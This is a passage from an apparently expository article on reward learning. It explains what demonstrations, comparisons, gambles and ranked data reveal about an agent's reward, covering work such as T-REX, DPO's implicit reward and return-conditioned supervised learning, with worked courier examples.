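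The score in this test also differs from the one in the theorem. Li and colleagues gave each token 7% less weight than the one before, down to a minimum of 3%, reached after about 50 tokens. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel, so the score depends on the part of the logits that the training loss doesn't constrain. The score may still be useful in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain its success.

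Another test used comparisons from four fields, and a prompt told the model which field to judge for. Each prompt did best in its own field. On academic comparisons, the model was right 76.9% of the time with the academic prompt and only 30.4% of the time with the entertainment prompt. The same network can therefore supply very different rewards, depending partly on the user's prompt.

Li and colleagues used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with gains of 1.4 to 10.7 points on individual benchmarks. They compared the trained model only with the original. In an example from the paper, the original model drifts into writing Python code and fails to solve the problem. Training a model to write more probable text could reduce such drifting without teaching it anything new about which answers are correct.

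### Evidence from a second environment

The reroute that exposed the wrong reward can also help to find the right one. Suppose the courier is seen going right 88% of the time after the change. Let c and y be the values of arriving at the customer and at the yard. Applying the formula before and after the change gives two expressions for how much more the left road earns than the right:

before: 2 − (c − y)

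after: −2 + (c − y)

If the reward has not changed, the two must be equal, so c − y = 2 and neither road is better in itself. The courier wants to reach the customer. If the courier had kept going left 88% of the time, the same calculation would give c = y, and the courier would be attracted to the left road itself.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two environments with the same states, actions and reward. Equating the two formulas for the reward gives one equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the two value functions. With ten states and four actions, that is 40 equations for 20 unknowns. If the environments differ enough for the equations to distinguish between the possible value functions, the reward is determined up to a constant. Two nearly identical environments may meet this condition but still be of little practical use, because small errors in the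 estimated policies then cause large errors in the reward. If no reward fits both policies, some assumption is wrong.

Observing the agent at a second discount factor can also distinguish rewards that produce identical behaviour at the first. In the example with A and B, the original and shaped rewards produce identical behaviour at γ = 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward. Under the original reward, staying in A and leaving it both earn 0, so the agent does each half the time. Under the shaped reward, leaving earns 2, so the agent usually leaves.

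A known deadline can also help if the reward stays the same over time. The last step has no future to consider, so choices there depend only on the immediate reward and any known terminal reward. Cao and colleagues work out when this is enough. One necessary condition is that there is a fixed number of steps after which any state could be reached. Text cannot meet this condition, because each state is everything written so far, and a text of ten tokens can't also be a text of 20. Text also offers no second environment, because adding a given token to a given text always has the same result. Behaviour is only one kind of evidence about a reward, and Joar Skalse and co-authors have ranked several kinds by how much ambiguity each leaves.

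### Errors in behaviour and errors in reward

So far the learner has known the demonstrator's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a learner that has only n recorded histories, and how fast the errors shrink as n grows. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as minutes and tolls, whose weights the learner has to estimate. They also assume an entropy-maximising learner with a fixed λ.

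Error in behaviour here means the KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution over histories to the learner's. If some choice of weights reproduces the demonstrator and every action has a single possible result, this error shrinks in proportion to d/n once n is large enough, so doubling the number of histories roughly halves it. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only in proportion to 1/√n.

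The squared error in the weights also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so halving the error itself takes four times as many histories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, apart from constants and logarithms, no method can improve on this rate in the same setting. However, they measure an error in the weights by how much it affects behaviour. Suppose the reward depends on minutes and miles, which almost always rise together. A learner could put far too much weight on minutes and far too little on miles and still predict the courier's routes. If such an error counts for only 0.0001 of its ordinary squared size, a measured squared error of 0.0001 could correspond to an ordinary squared error of 1.

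If minutes and miles always rose in exact proportion, no amount of data could separate their weights. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that any change in the weights changes behaviour, which also excludes potential shaping. The rate therefore applies only after the choice of features has removed the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe. If no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, the estimates approach the best available fit, which may not describe anything the demonstrator wants. The paper is purely theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call for experiments to see how the results carry over to practice.

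### Telling goals from mistakes

The formula for the reward also requires a value for λ, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator makes mistakes. The courier's 80 bridge trips and 20 ferry trips imply that the bridge is better by λ ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39λ. If λ is worth 7.2 minutes, the bridge is better by about ten minutes, which is the difference in travel time, so the courier cares only about speed and the ferry trips are lapses. If λ is worth 3.6 minutes, the bridge is better by about five minutes, so the courier must enjoy the ferry enough to make up for the other five. Both explanations fit the log equally well.

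Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and captures the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Observing the person in more environments need not help, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour in all of them.

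One might hope to rule out such contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. For a courier who always takes the bridge, they would consider explanations such as these:

- The courier wants nothing and takes the bridge regardless.
- The courier always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is for taking the bridge.
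- The courier always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is for doing anything else.

All three explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. A program that describes a planner and a reward can produce the policy with one extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone, and each of the three is only a few instructions longer than that shortest program.

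A realistic explanation is probably longer. It might be that the courier wants to be fast but underestimates queues, and it would have to specify by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this requires information the policy doesn't contain. People disagree about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and the same person may judge it differently after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any explanation has a mirror image of about the same length, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. For example, a courier who wants speed and usually achieves it can also be described as wanting delay and usually failing to achieve it.

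One reply is that a program's length depends on the programming language. A language could be designed in which a single symbol stands for the realistic explanation, making that explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a reward are short to write. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so the result is less clear-cut than a theorem about all languages would be.

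People also infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer rewards. Inferring rewards is therefore still worth attempting, but the result is a reason to state the assumptions used.

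The entropy model is one such assumption, since it treats mistakes as random and makes those that lose a lot of reward rare. It fails when mistakes are systematic. For example, a courier who misreads the timetable and takes the slow ferry every day would appear to prefer it. Researchers have instead modelled particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, or started from a model of random mistakes and let it adapt to the data. Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited time for thought. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to carry out, and object that it assumes human goals roughly match evolution's.

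The problem matters for a learner that tries to outperform the demonstrator, because it must decide which parts of the demonstrator's behaviour to correct.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Watching someone learn can reveal preferences that their settled behaviour does not. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) give the example of a person choosing between two actions. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the fruit is switched. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers.

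If ε is 0.5, the actions make no difference to the fruit, so a person who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, and their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. Someone who doesn't know it chooses at random the first time and then reacts to the result. If they get an apple and repeat the action, they probably prefer apples, and if they switch, they probably prefer bananas. This evidence is equally strong for every ε. But when ε is small, the person who already knows how the actions work reveals more, because even their first choice is informative.

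The same effect can separate rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Suppose an agent in the example with A and B starts with an estimate of 0 for every action and adjusts its estimates as rewards arrive. The first time it moves from A to B, it earns 0 under the original reward, which makes it no more likely to move again, but 2 under the shaped reward, which does. The first time it stays in B, it earns 1 under the original reward but −1 under the shaped one, which makes it less likely to stay. The agent may eventually learn the same policy under both rewards, but its early behaviour will differ.

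Giles and Chan tested this in a small simulated environment with four possible rewards, constructed so that a fixed demonstrator would act identically under all of them. For each reward, their method simulates what a learner with that reward would have experienced and checks how well the simulation predicts the learner's next actions. 500 recorded histories from the fixed demonstrator gave no information about which reward was true. When the learning demonstrator acted with relatively little randomness, the method identified the true reward from that demonstrator's histories with near certainty.

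In a less contrived test on a five-by-five grid, the learning demonstrator could reveal more about the reward than the fixed one when both acted fairly randomly, but the fixed one revealed more when both acted more consistently.

The observer has to know whether the demonstrator is learning or fixed. The grid had 25 possible rewards, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. When the observer treated a learning demonstrator as fixed, or a fixed one as learning, it gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%, even after 181 histories. Giles and Chan found that an observer that knew the demonstrator was learning, but had some details of the learning rule wrong, still did well in most cases. All their demonstrators were simulated, and people may learn in ways that fit none of these rules.

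The courier who alternated between ferry and bridge for 40 trips and then took the bridge for the next 60 shows how the error arises. An observer who assumes a fixed policy sees an 80/20 split and concludes that the bridge is better by only 1.39λ. The last 60 trips suggest a much larger difference, since a courier who took the bridge with 80% probability on each trip would take it 60 times in a row only about once in 650,000 attempts.

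Researchers often let people practise before recording them, and Giles and Chan's results support this when the observer assumes the demonstrator isn't learning. But an observer who can model the learning may lose valuable evidence if the practice isn't recorded.

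## What preference evidence would settle the reward?

Recorded behaviour often fits several rewards, and one way to choose among them is to ask someone to compare histories. Suppose the courier's employer compares three. In history A the parcel arrives after 20 minutes, in B after 30, and in C the courier loses it. The employer prefers A to B and B to C. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C fit this ranking, but so do 1, 0.1 and 0, which would suit a parcel that is nearly useless after 25 minutes.

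These rewards lead to different choices when a route is risky. Suppose the bridge always leads to B, while a new shortcut leads to A half the time and to C otherwise. The shortcut is worth 0.5 on average under either reward, so the courier should take the bridge if B is worth 0.9 and the shortcut if B is worth 0.1. Asking the employer to rank the three histories again can't show which reward is correct, because the employer would give the same answers.

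### Gambles and choice rates

The employer could settle this by comparing B with an even gamble between A and C. If the employer prefers B, then B is worth more than 0.5. Repeating the comparison with different odds narrows the range further. If each answer halves the range, seven answers locate B's value to within 0.01. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is built the same way.

Repeated choices between certain histories can also reveal the size of a difference, provided that the employer makes mistakes in the right way. In a Boltzmann comparison, the probability of choosing A over B is

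P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

where a larger β means more consistent choices. With β = 1, the employer chooses A over B 52% of the time if B is worth 0.9, and 71% of the time if B is worth 0.1. A hundred repetitions would usually be enough to tell these rates apart.

If β is unknown, we can still determine B's reward by also observing choices between B and C. The log-odds of choosing one option over another are β times the difference in their rewards, so β cancels when we divide the log-odds for one pair by those for the other. The log-odds of choosing B over C are nine times those of choosing A over B if B is worth 0.9, and one-ninth as large if B is worth 0.1.

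All of this depends on how the employer's error rate varies with the difference in reward between the two histories. If the employer picked the worse history 10% of the time however large the difference, they would choose A over B 90% of the time under both rewards, and we could learn only the ranking from the choice rates.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward each kind of evidence would fail to detect. They assume unlimited data, a known environment and discount factor, and a reward that may depend on an action's result as well as the action itself. They define a transition as a state, an action and the state that follows.

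| Evidence | What it leaves undetermined | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? | Enough in a new environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states the demonstrator visits | Yes, from the usual starting states | No |
| Demonstrations with Boltzmann mistakes | Potential shaping; how an action's average reward divides among its possible results; unreachable transitions | Yes | No |
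| Return labels: the exact total reward of each complete history | Potential shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state; unreachable transitions | Yes | Yes, if it adds no transition that was unreachable before |
| Noiseless comparisons | The scale of the reward, and often the relative sizes of differences | Not in general, if actions have random results | No |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state; unreachable transitions | Yes | Yes, if it adds no transition that was unreachable before |
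| Boltzmann comparisons of partial histories of any length | Only impossible transitions | Yes | Yes, if it adds no transition that was impossible before |
| Comparisons between gambles over complete histories | The scale; potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state; unreachable transitions | Yes | Yes, if it adds no transition that was unreachable before |

Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations fail in new environments. The conditional "yes" entries follow from what each kind of evidence leaves undetermined about the reward, because potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor.

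Demonstrations fail because different rewards can explain the same choices. Suppose the ferry is on time for 90% of crossings, and the courier's choices imply that taking it is worth 4 on average. An on-time crossing could be worth 5 and a late one −5, since 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4. They could also be worth 3 and 13, which give the same average. If the ferry is on time only half the time next year, taking it will be worth 0 under the first pair of values and 8 under the second. If the bridge is worth 3, the courier should then switch to it in the first case and stay with the ferry in the second.

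According to the theorem, if the probabilities of an action's results change in the new environment, the undetermined part of the reward can give that action any average reward there. This requires a reward that can vary with the result. Return labels and comparisons avoid the problem because they score on-time and late crossings separately. But they can't determine the reward when engineers reroute a road to somewhere it has never led, because no history from the old map contains that journey.

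The table also implies that a judge who makes Boltzmann mistakes can provide more information than one who makes none. The frequency of the mistakes shows how much better one option is than the other, which matters when actions have random results. In practice, this requires that the mistakes follow the assumed formula and that the judge repeat each comparison enough times to measure how often they occur.

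Combining two kinds of evidence helps when each rules out something the other leaves open. Skalse and colleagues observe that most kinds of evidence leave similar questions open if they all come from one environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments.

### What people judge when they compare clips

Complete histories can be too long for anyone to compare, so researchers usually show people short clips from them. A clip stops before its consequences are over, and the learner needs a model of how people take this into account. The choice probability usually has the Boltzmann form, but proposals differ on which score goes into it. For a clip that passes through states s₀, s₁, … and ends in s_T, they are

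reward so far = ∑ r(sₜ, aₜ)

regret = ∑ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

reward so far plus expected future value = ∑ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

Here V\*(s) is the most reward an agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the most it can expect if it begins with action a. Regret therefore measures how much expected reward each action in the clip gives up, and people prefer the clip with less regret. V(s_T) is the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow the clip, and it may be wrong.

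Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which the reward so far is a poor guide to what people prefer. In one clip a car speeds towards a brick wall, and in the other a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher reward so far because the car has not yet hit the wall, while the scrape has already lowered the reward in the second. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, as they would if they judged by regret or included the expected future value.

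The regret and expected-future-value accounts of preference can predict different choices when outcomes depend on luck. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, so a clip in which the ticket wins has both high regret and high reward. When nothing is random and the person's estimates are correct, regret equals V\*(s₀) minus the sum of the reward so far and the expected future value. If two clips also start in the same state, both accounts predict the same choice.

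### When comparisons fail to reveal the best policy

Knox and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons by regret always reveal the optimal policies, while noiseless comparisons by reward so far may not. In their example, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability, so the risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who judges by reward so far ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. Someone who judges by regret ranks both risky outcomes, including the loss, above the safe one if the prize is 11 and below it if the prize is 9.

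The regret result is less surprising given that a person who can rank clips by regret already knows which actions are optimal. The learner gets this knowledge from their comparisons, much as it would from good demonstrations. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people have this knowledge, and expect the assumption to be less accurate where people have less expertise.

Comparing equally long clips by the reward collected in them also cannot detect a constant added to every step's reward, even though that constant can change the best behaviour. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, which ends the task. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the total for every three-step clip by 6, so choices between these clips stay the same, whether or not the choices are noisy. But the robot now gets a reward of 1 for each step and does best by never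 reaching the goal. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing comparisons between clips of different lengths, including empty ones.

Knox and colleagues also tested the accounts on people. They recruited subjects online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step usually cost a dollar or two. Each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing subjects who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

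Knox and colleagues used the average log-loss to measure how well each model predicted preferences it had not been fitted to. Guessing gives 0.69, the reward-so-far model scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57. Both improvements are modest, but subjects could also answer "same", and no model can score below 0.69 on those pairs. Among pairs with the same difference in reward so far, subjects still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

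With about 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model also produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the reward-so-far model did. With 181 or more, both models always produced one. Some of the clips had been chosen specifically to help the reward-so-far model, and without them it did worse than acting at random.

The study shows that people consider what will happen after a clip ends, but it provides little evidence about whether they forgive bad luck, because the game had no random outcomes. The subjects had also just learned how the game worked. In less familiar environments, people may be wrong about what comes next.

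### Separating goals from beliefs

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that a learner can recover the reward even when the person's expectations are wrong, if the learner models those expectations explicitly. The theorem assumes that a reward that depends on the state and action represents the person's preferences over infinite histories and over gambles between them. It also assumes that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, using one fixed policy and one fixed set of beliefs about the environment, and prefers the clip with the better continuation. The imagined future may depend on where a clip ends, but only temporarily.

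Under these assumptions, some reward r and value function V reproduce all of the person's choices between clips when each clip is scored by its reward so far plus its expected future value. Whenever r and V do this, r ranks the never-ending histories as the person does. The learner doesn't need to know the person's beliefs, because it infers their effect on choices as part of V.

This works partly because V cancels when two clips end in the same state, leaving only the rewards within the clips. Long clips can also replace gambles. In the opening example, someone could compare two deliveries like B with one like A followed by one like C. Assuming the rewards of successive deliveries are added together, the two like B total 1.8 if B is worth 0.9 and 0.2 if B is worth 0.1, while the other pair totals 1 in both cases. A single noiseless answer then shows which of the two values B has.

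The theorem still does not determine the scale of the reward or a constant added to every step. The constant does not change which behaviour is best, because the histories never end. A task that stops at a goal fits the theorem only if we treat it as continuing forever in a final state, and the learner must then infer that state's reward too.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the approach on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One knew the walls were solid, while the other believed the robot could leave through one side and reappear on the opposite side. They made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce its typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that ended in the same state made learning faster. The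 simulated people followed the assumed model of choice exactly, so the experiment tests the learning method but not whether real people choose that way.

### How the wrong account produces the wrong reward

Suppose an employer judges clips by reward so far plus expected future value, but the learner assumes that only the reward so far counts. In one clip, the courier takes a toll road, earns 0 and ends near the customer, where the employer expects a further 1. In the other, the courier takes a free road, earns 0.5 and ends in traffic, where the employer expects a further −1. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so with β = 1 the employer chooses the toll road 82% of the time. If most of the data consist of pairs like this, the learner will conclude that toll roads themselves earn more reward. It may then choose them even when both roads lead to the same place.

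A learner can also make the opposite mistake, assuming that people judge by regret when they judge by reward so far. Suppose the courier receives a reward of −0.1 for each step it stays at a good depot and 0 for the step in which it leaves for a bad one. Each step at the bad depot, including the step back, gives −1. Someone who judges one-step clips by reward so far prefers leaving to staying, so a learner that assumes regret will infer that leaving is the better decision. Even if the learner returns at the next step each time, its reward averages −0.5 per step, compared with −0.1 for staying.

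Under the regret account, a learner can also infer the wrong reward when the person has false beliefs. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. A wall blocks the left edge of the grid, but the person believes that the robot can leave there and reappear near the treasure on the right, so they prefer clips in which it heads left. A learner that models the wall and assumes that the person knows about it can explain this preference only by a large reward for moving left.

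In theory, the safest of the three learning models is the one that assumes people judge by reward so far plus expected future value. It recovers the right reward even from someone who considers only the reward so far, since it can set the value function V to zero. It also works with judgements based on regret if the person's beliefs about the environment are correct, but none of the three models is reliable for such judgements if those beliefs are false. The more flexible model also needs more data, because it has to estimate V along with the reward.

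### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Preferences can help a learner do better than its demonstrator. T-REX, a method Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give each state a reward, so that better demonstrations receive higher total rewards. The network is trained to maximise the probability of the given ranking under a Boltzmann model that compares the totals of each pair of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise the inferred reward.

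A ranking of demonstrations rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, because that reward would make every pair a tie. The ranking also gives information about what to avoid, because it includes poor demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to run forwards. They obtained poor demonstrations by training an agent with the true reward, saving its policy at regular intervals, and keeping only the early attempts. They ranked these by their true total reward but didn't show the totals to the learner. The network learned from 5,000 pairs of clips, each 50 steps long, and treated a clip as better if it came from a higher-ranked demonstration. This mislabels some pairs, because a good run can contain a bad stretch, but it turns a few demonstrations into many comparisons. Across the robot tasks and a set of Atari games, T-REX often performed more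 than twice as well as the best demonstration.

The ranking alone can't explain this success. Suppose an employer ranks trips of 30, 40 and 50 minutes from best to worst. "Faster is better" fits the ranking, but so does "the closer to 30 minutes, the better". Only a learner that settles on the first rule will take a new tunnel that cuts the trip to 25 minutes. T-REX outperformed its demonstrations because the features its networks associated with a higher rank continued to matter at higher levels of performance. This is plausible for running speed, but the ranking doesn't guarantee it for other tasks.

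One response is to keep track of all the rewards that fit. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, use the same kind of comparisons to estimate a probability distribution over rewards. Earlier Bayesian methods had to solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward. This one only adds up the candidate's rewards along the recorded demonstrations, so it can draw 100,000 candidates in five minutes on a laptop. A developer can then check how well a policy would do under nearly all of them. In the tunnel example, the result would be uncertain as long as both explanations of the ranking remained probable. The method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features it has already learned, so its probabilities are reliable only if those features are adequate.

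### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Developers who train a language model on preferences usually want it to stay close to a reference model, often the version from before this stage of training. They therefore look for the policy that maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the policy to the reference. For a prompt x and an answer y, the solution is

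π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ)/Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when someone compares two of them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the remaining term into the Boltzmann formula and adjusts π to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The trained policy therefore implies a reward through the ratio π/π_ref.

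For example, suppose people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, or at odds of four to one. With λ = 1, DPO should make the ratio of the two answers' probabilities four times as large as it is under the reference model. If the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, a policy that gives them 0.4 and 0.05 fits the preference exactly.

The reward that Li and colleagues extract from a language model depends on how likely the model is to write an answer, while DPO's depends on how much preference training has changed that probability. DPO's reward therefore doesn't favour a common misconception unless the people comparing answers prefer it.

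DPO does not remove the ambiguities of comparison data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO and separately trained reward models both determine differences in reward only for the comparisons that the data cover. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a similar point about items that no chain of comparisons connects. If people compare poems only with other poems, the data can't determine whether a particular poem is better than a particular piece of code, unless the model's features connect them. A network will still score both, but the difference between the scores comes from how the network generalises.

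### Comparing whole policies

A policy produces a probability distribution over histories, so choosing between two policies is a choice between gambles. The employer in the opening example can reveal whether B is worth more than 0.5 by choosing between a courier who always takes the bridge and one who always takes the shortcut. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes such comparisons as a new kind of evidence. Each comparison rules out the rewards under which the rejected policy would have earned more. However, the comparisons can only include gambles that some policy can produce, and the person must know roughly what each policy leads to.

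Lazzati and Metelli also consider what a learner should do when several rewards remain. They object that most existing methods arbitrarily pick one and treat it as true. They recommend choosing the option whose largest loss across the remaining rewards is smallest.

In the courier example, suppose the employer has only ranked the histories, so B could be worth anything between 0 and 1. Always taking the bridge could lose up to 0.5 if B is worth almost nothing, and always taking the shortcut could also lose up to 0.5 if B is worth almost as much as A. Choosing between them by a coin toss limits the expected loss to 0.25. If the employer then says that the bridge policy is better, B must be worth at least 0.5, so always taking the bridge loses nothing, even though B's exact value is still unknown.

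Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers of language models ultimately need preferences over whole models. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the style of its answers to two other prompts. The second wins two of three comparisons, but the first is far better if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2.

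Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the most preferred model if its data record only which answer to each prompt is better. The theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, so it doesn't depend on disagreement between people. It assumes that no available model gives the best answer to every prompt, so the developer has to make trade-offs. To show that such trade-offs occur, they followed 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

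Boltzmann choice rates would solve this problem if they measured importance. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that they do, since people would nearly always choose correct spelling over an obvious error and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The two rates would be almost the same, although the medical improvement matters much more. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison of each pair, too few to estimate a rate from that pair alone. A model can still estimate one by pooling similar pairs, but the estimate then depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

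Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five people, who reported that each took roughly 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A version of DPO trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. This suggests that the amounts aren't just noise, although the test favours the method trained on the same kind of data. Nobody actually paid, and the method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a given person in every context.

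### When the comparisons come from many people

Datasets usually pool the choices of many people, who may not share a reward. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but no single reward can reproduce the majority's choices. The best Boltzmann fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair, when the true rate is 67%.

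More data won't remove this error, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* shows that a better model of the answers can make it worse. A reward model scores answers through features that its network extracts. Crude features worsen predictions by missing real differences between answers. Richer features capture those differences but expose more comparisons that no single reward can rank consistently. The paper divides the excess loss exactly into a part from missed differences and a part from inconsistent comparisons, and extends the result to DPO. It also shows that training the features and the reward together is not guaranteed to find the best balance between the two.

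Pooling also changes what people have an incentive to report. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies a model in which each person's reported preferences affect the trained system in proportion to their share of the data. It proves that almost anyone can gain by exaggerating. Someone who would honestly choose fast deliveries 71% of the time can have more influence by choosing them 90% of the time, because the learner infers a stronger preference from the higher rate. No report is best for that person, because exaggerating more would always do better.

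## Does imitating only the successful histories maximise reward?

Some records already contain the reward, so nobody has to infer it or ask people to compare clips. Games record scores, and developers can run programs against tests. A learner could imitate the high-scoring histories and give the rest less weight, or none. This keeps the simplicity of supervised learning, but the learner can also end up imitating bad decisions that turned out well by luck.

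Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always gives a reward of 2. The gamble gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, an average of 1. The record contains 1,000 histories, and the demonstrator chose each action in 500 of them. The return, or total reward, was 2 in the 500 safe histories, 10 in 50 of the gambles and 0 in the other 450. The demonstrator's average return was 1.5, and an agent that maximised expected reward would always choose the safe action.

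### Filtering, weighting and conditioning

The simplest method is to delete the poor histories and clone the rest. *Agent Q* (2024) describes this for language models, using a reward model or an automatic checker to select which histories to keep. In the example, keeping the best 5% of histories leaves only the 50 winning gambles. The copy then always gambles and earns 1 on average, less than the demonstrator. Keeping every history with a return of at least 2 leaves 500 safe choices and 50 gambles, so the copy gambles one time in 11 and earns about 1.91.

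A learner can instead weight each history by its reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes the objective as

∑ μ(z) × R(z) × log π(z), summed over histories z with positive reward

where μ(z) is the probability of the history in the data and R(z) is its reward. Ordinary cloning of a filtered record is the special case in which every remaining history has a reward of 1. In the example, the safe histories have a total weight of 500 × 2 = 1,000, and the winning gambles have a total weight of 50 × 10 = 500. The copy therefore chooses the safe action two thirds of the time and earns about 1.67. The losing gambles have no weight, but they still matter, because each one is a gamble that could have added 10 to the total and didn't. If the copy collects new histories and repeats the process, the odds in favour of the safe action double each time, and after ten rounds they exceed 1,000 to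 one.

The third method, outcome conditioning, keeps all the histories. It trains a policy to predict each action from the state and the return that followed, then runs the policy with a high return as input. The best-known example, the Decision Transformer (2021), also takes the earlier steps of the history as input. *RvS* (2021) puts reward-conditioned and goal-conditioned methods into a common framework.

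With unlimited data, Bayes' rule determines what such a policy learns. If β is the demonstrator's policy and g the requested return, then

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a)/P(g | s)

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for several returns at once, so that a user can request a combination of outcomes. In the example, requesting a return of 10 gives the gamble a probability of 0.5 × 0.1/0.05 = 1. The policy therefore always gambles and gets an average return of 1, a tenth of what the user requested. More data would not help, because every history with a return of 10 began with the gamble. Requesting a return of 2 would produce the best policy, but the user would have to know to request 2.

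### When asking for a high return works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a guarantee under three conditions. Each action must have a usual result, from which the environment departs with probability at most ε. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the demonstrator's histories must achieve exactly the requested return. The request must also fall by the amount of each reward as it arrives. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, then

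requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If nothing is random after the starting state, ε is 0 and the policy obtains the return the user asks for, because actions that worked once will work again. Asking for the best achievable return then gives an optimal policy, provided that the demonstrator sometimes achieved it. For the gamble, after dividing all the payoffs by 10, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05. The bound is then 2.2, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1.

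Choosing a better request doesn't always solve the problem. In one of their examples, a good action usually gives a reward of 1 and a bad action rarely does, but the demonstrator usually chooses the bad one. Suppose the probabilities of success are 0.9 and 0.1, and the demonstrator chooses the good action 10% of the time. Successes then come equally often from both actions (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a policy asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time. Its expected reward is 0.5, while always choosing the good action would give 0.9. The only other return in the record is 0, and a policy asked for 0 chooses the bad action nearly always.

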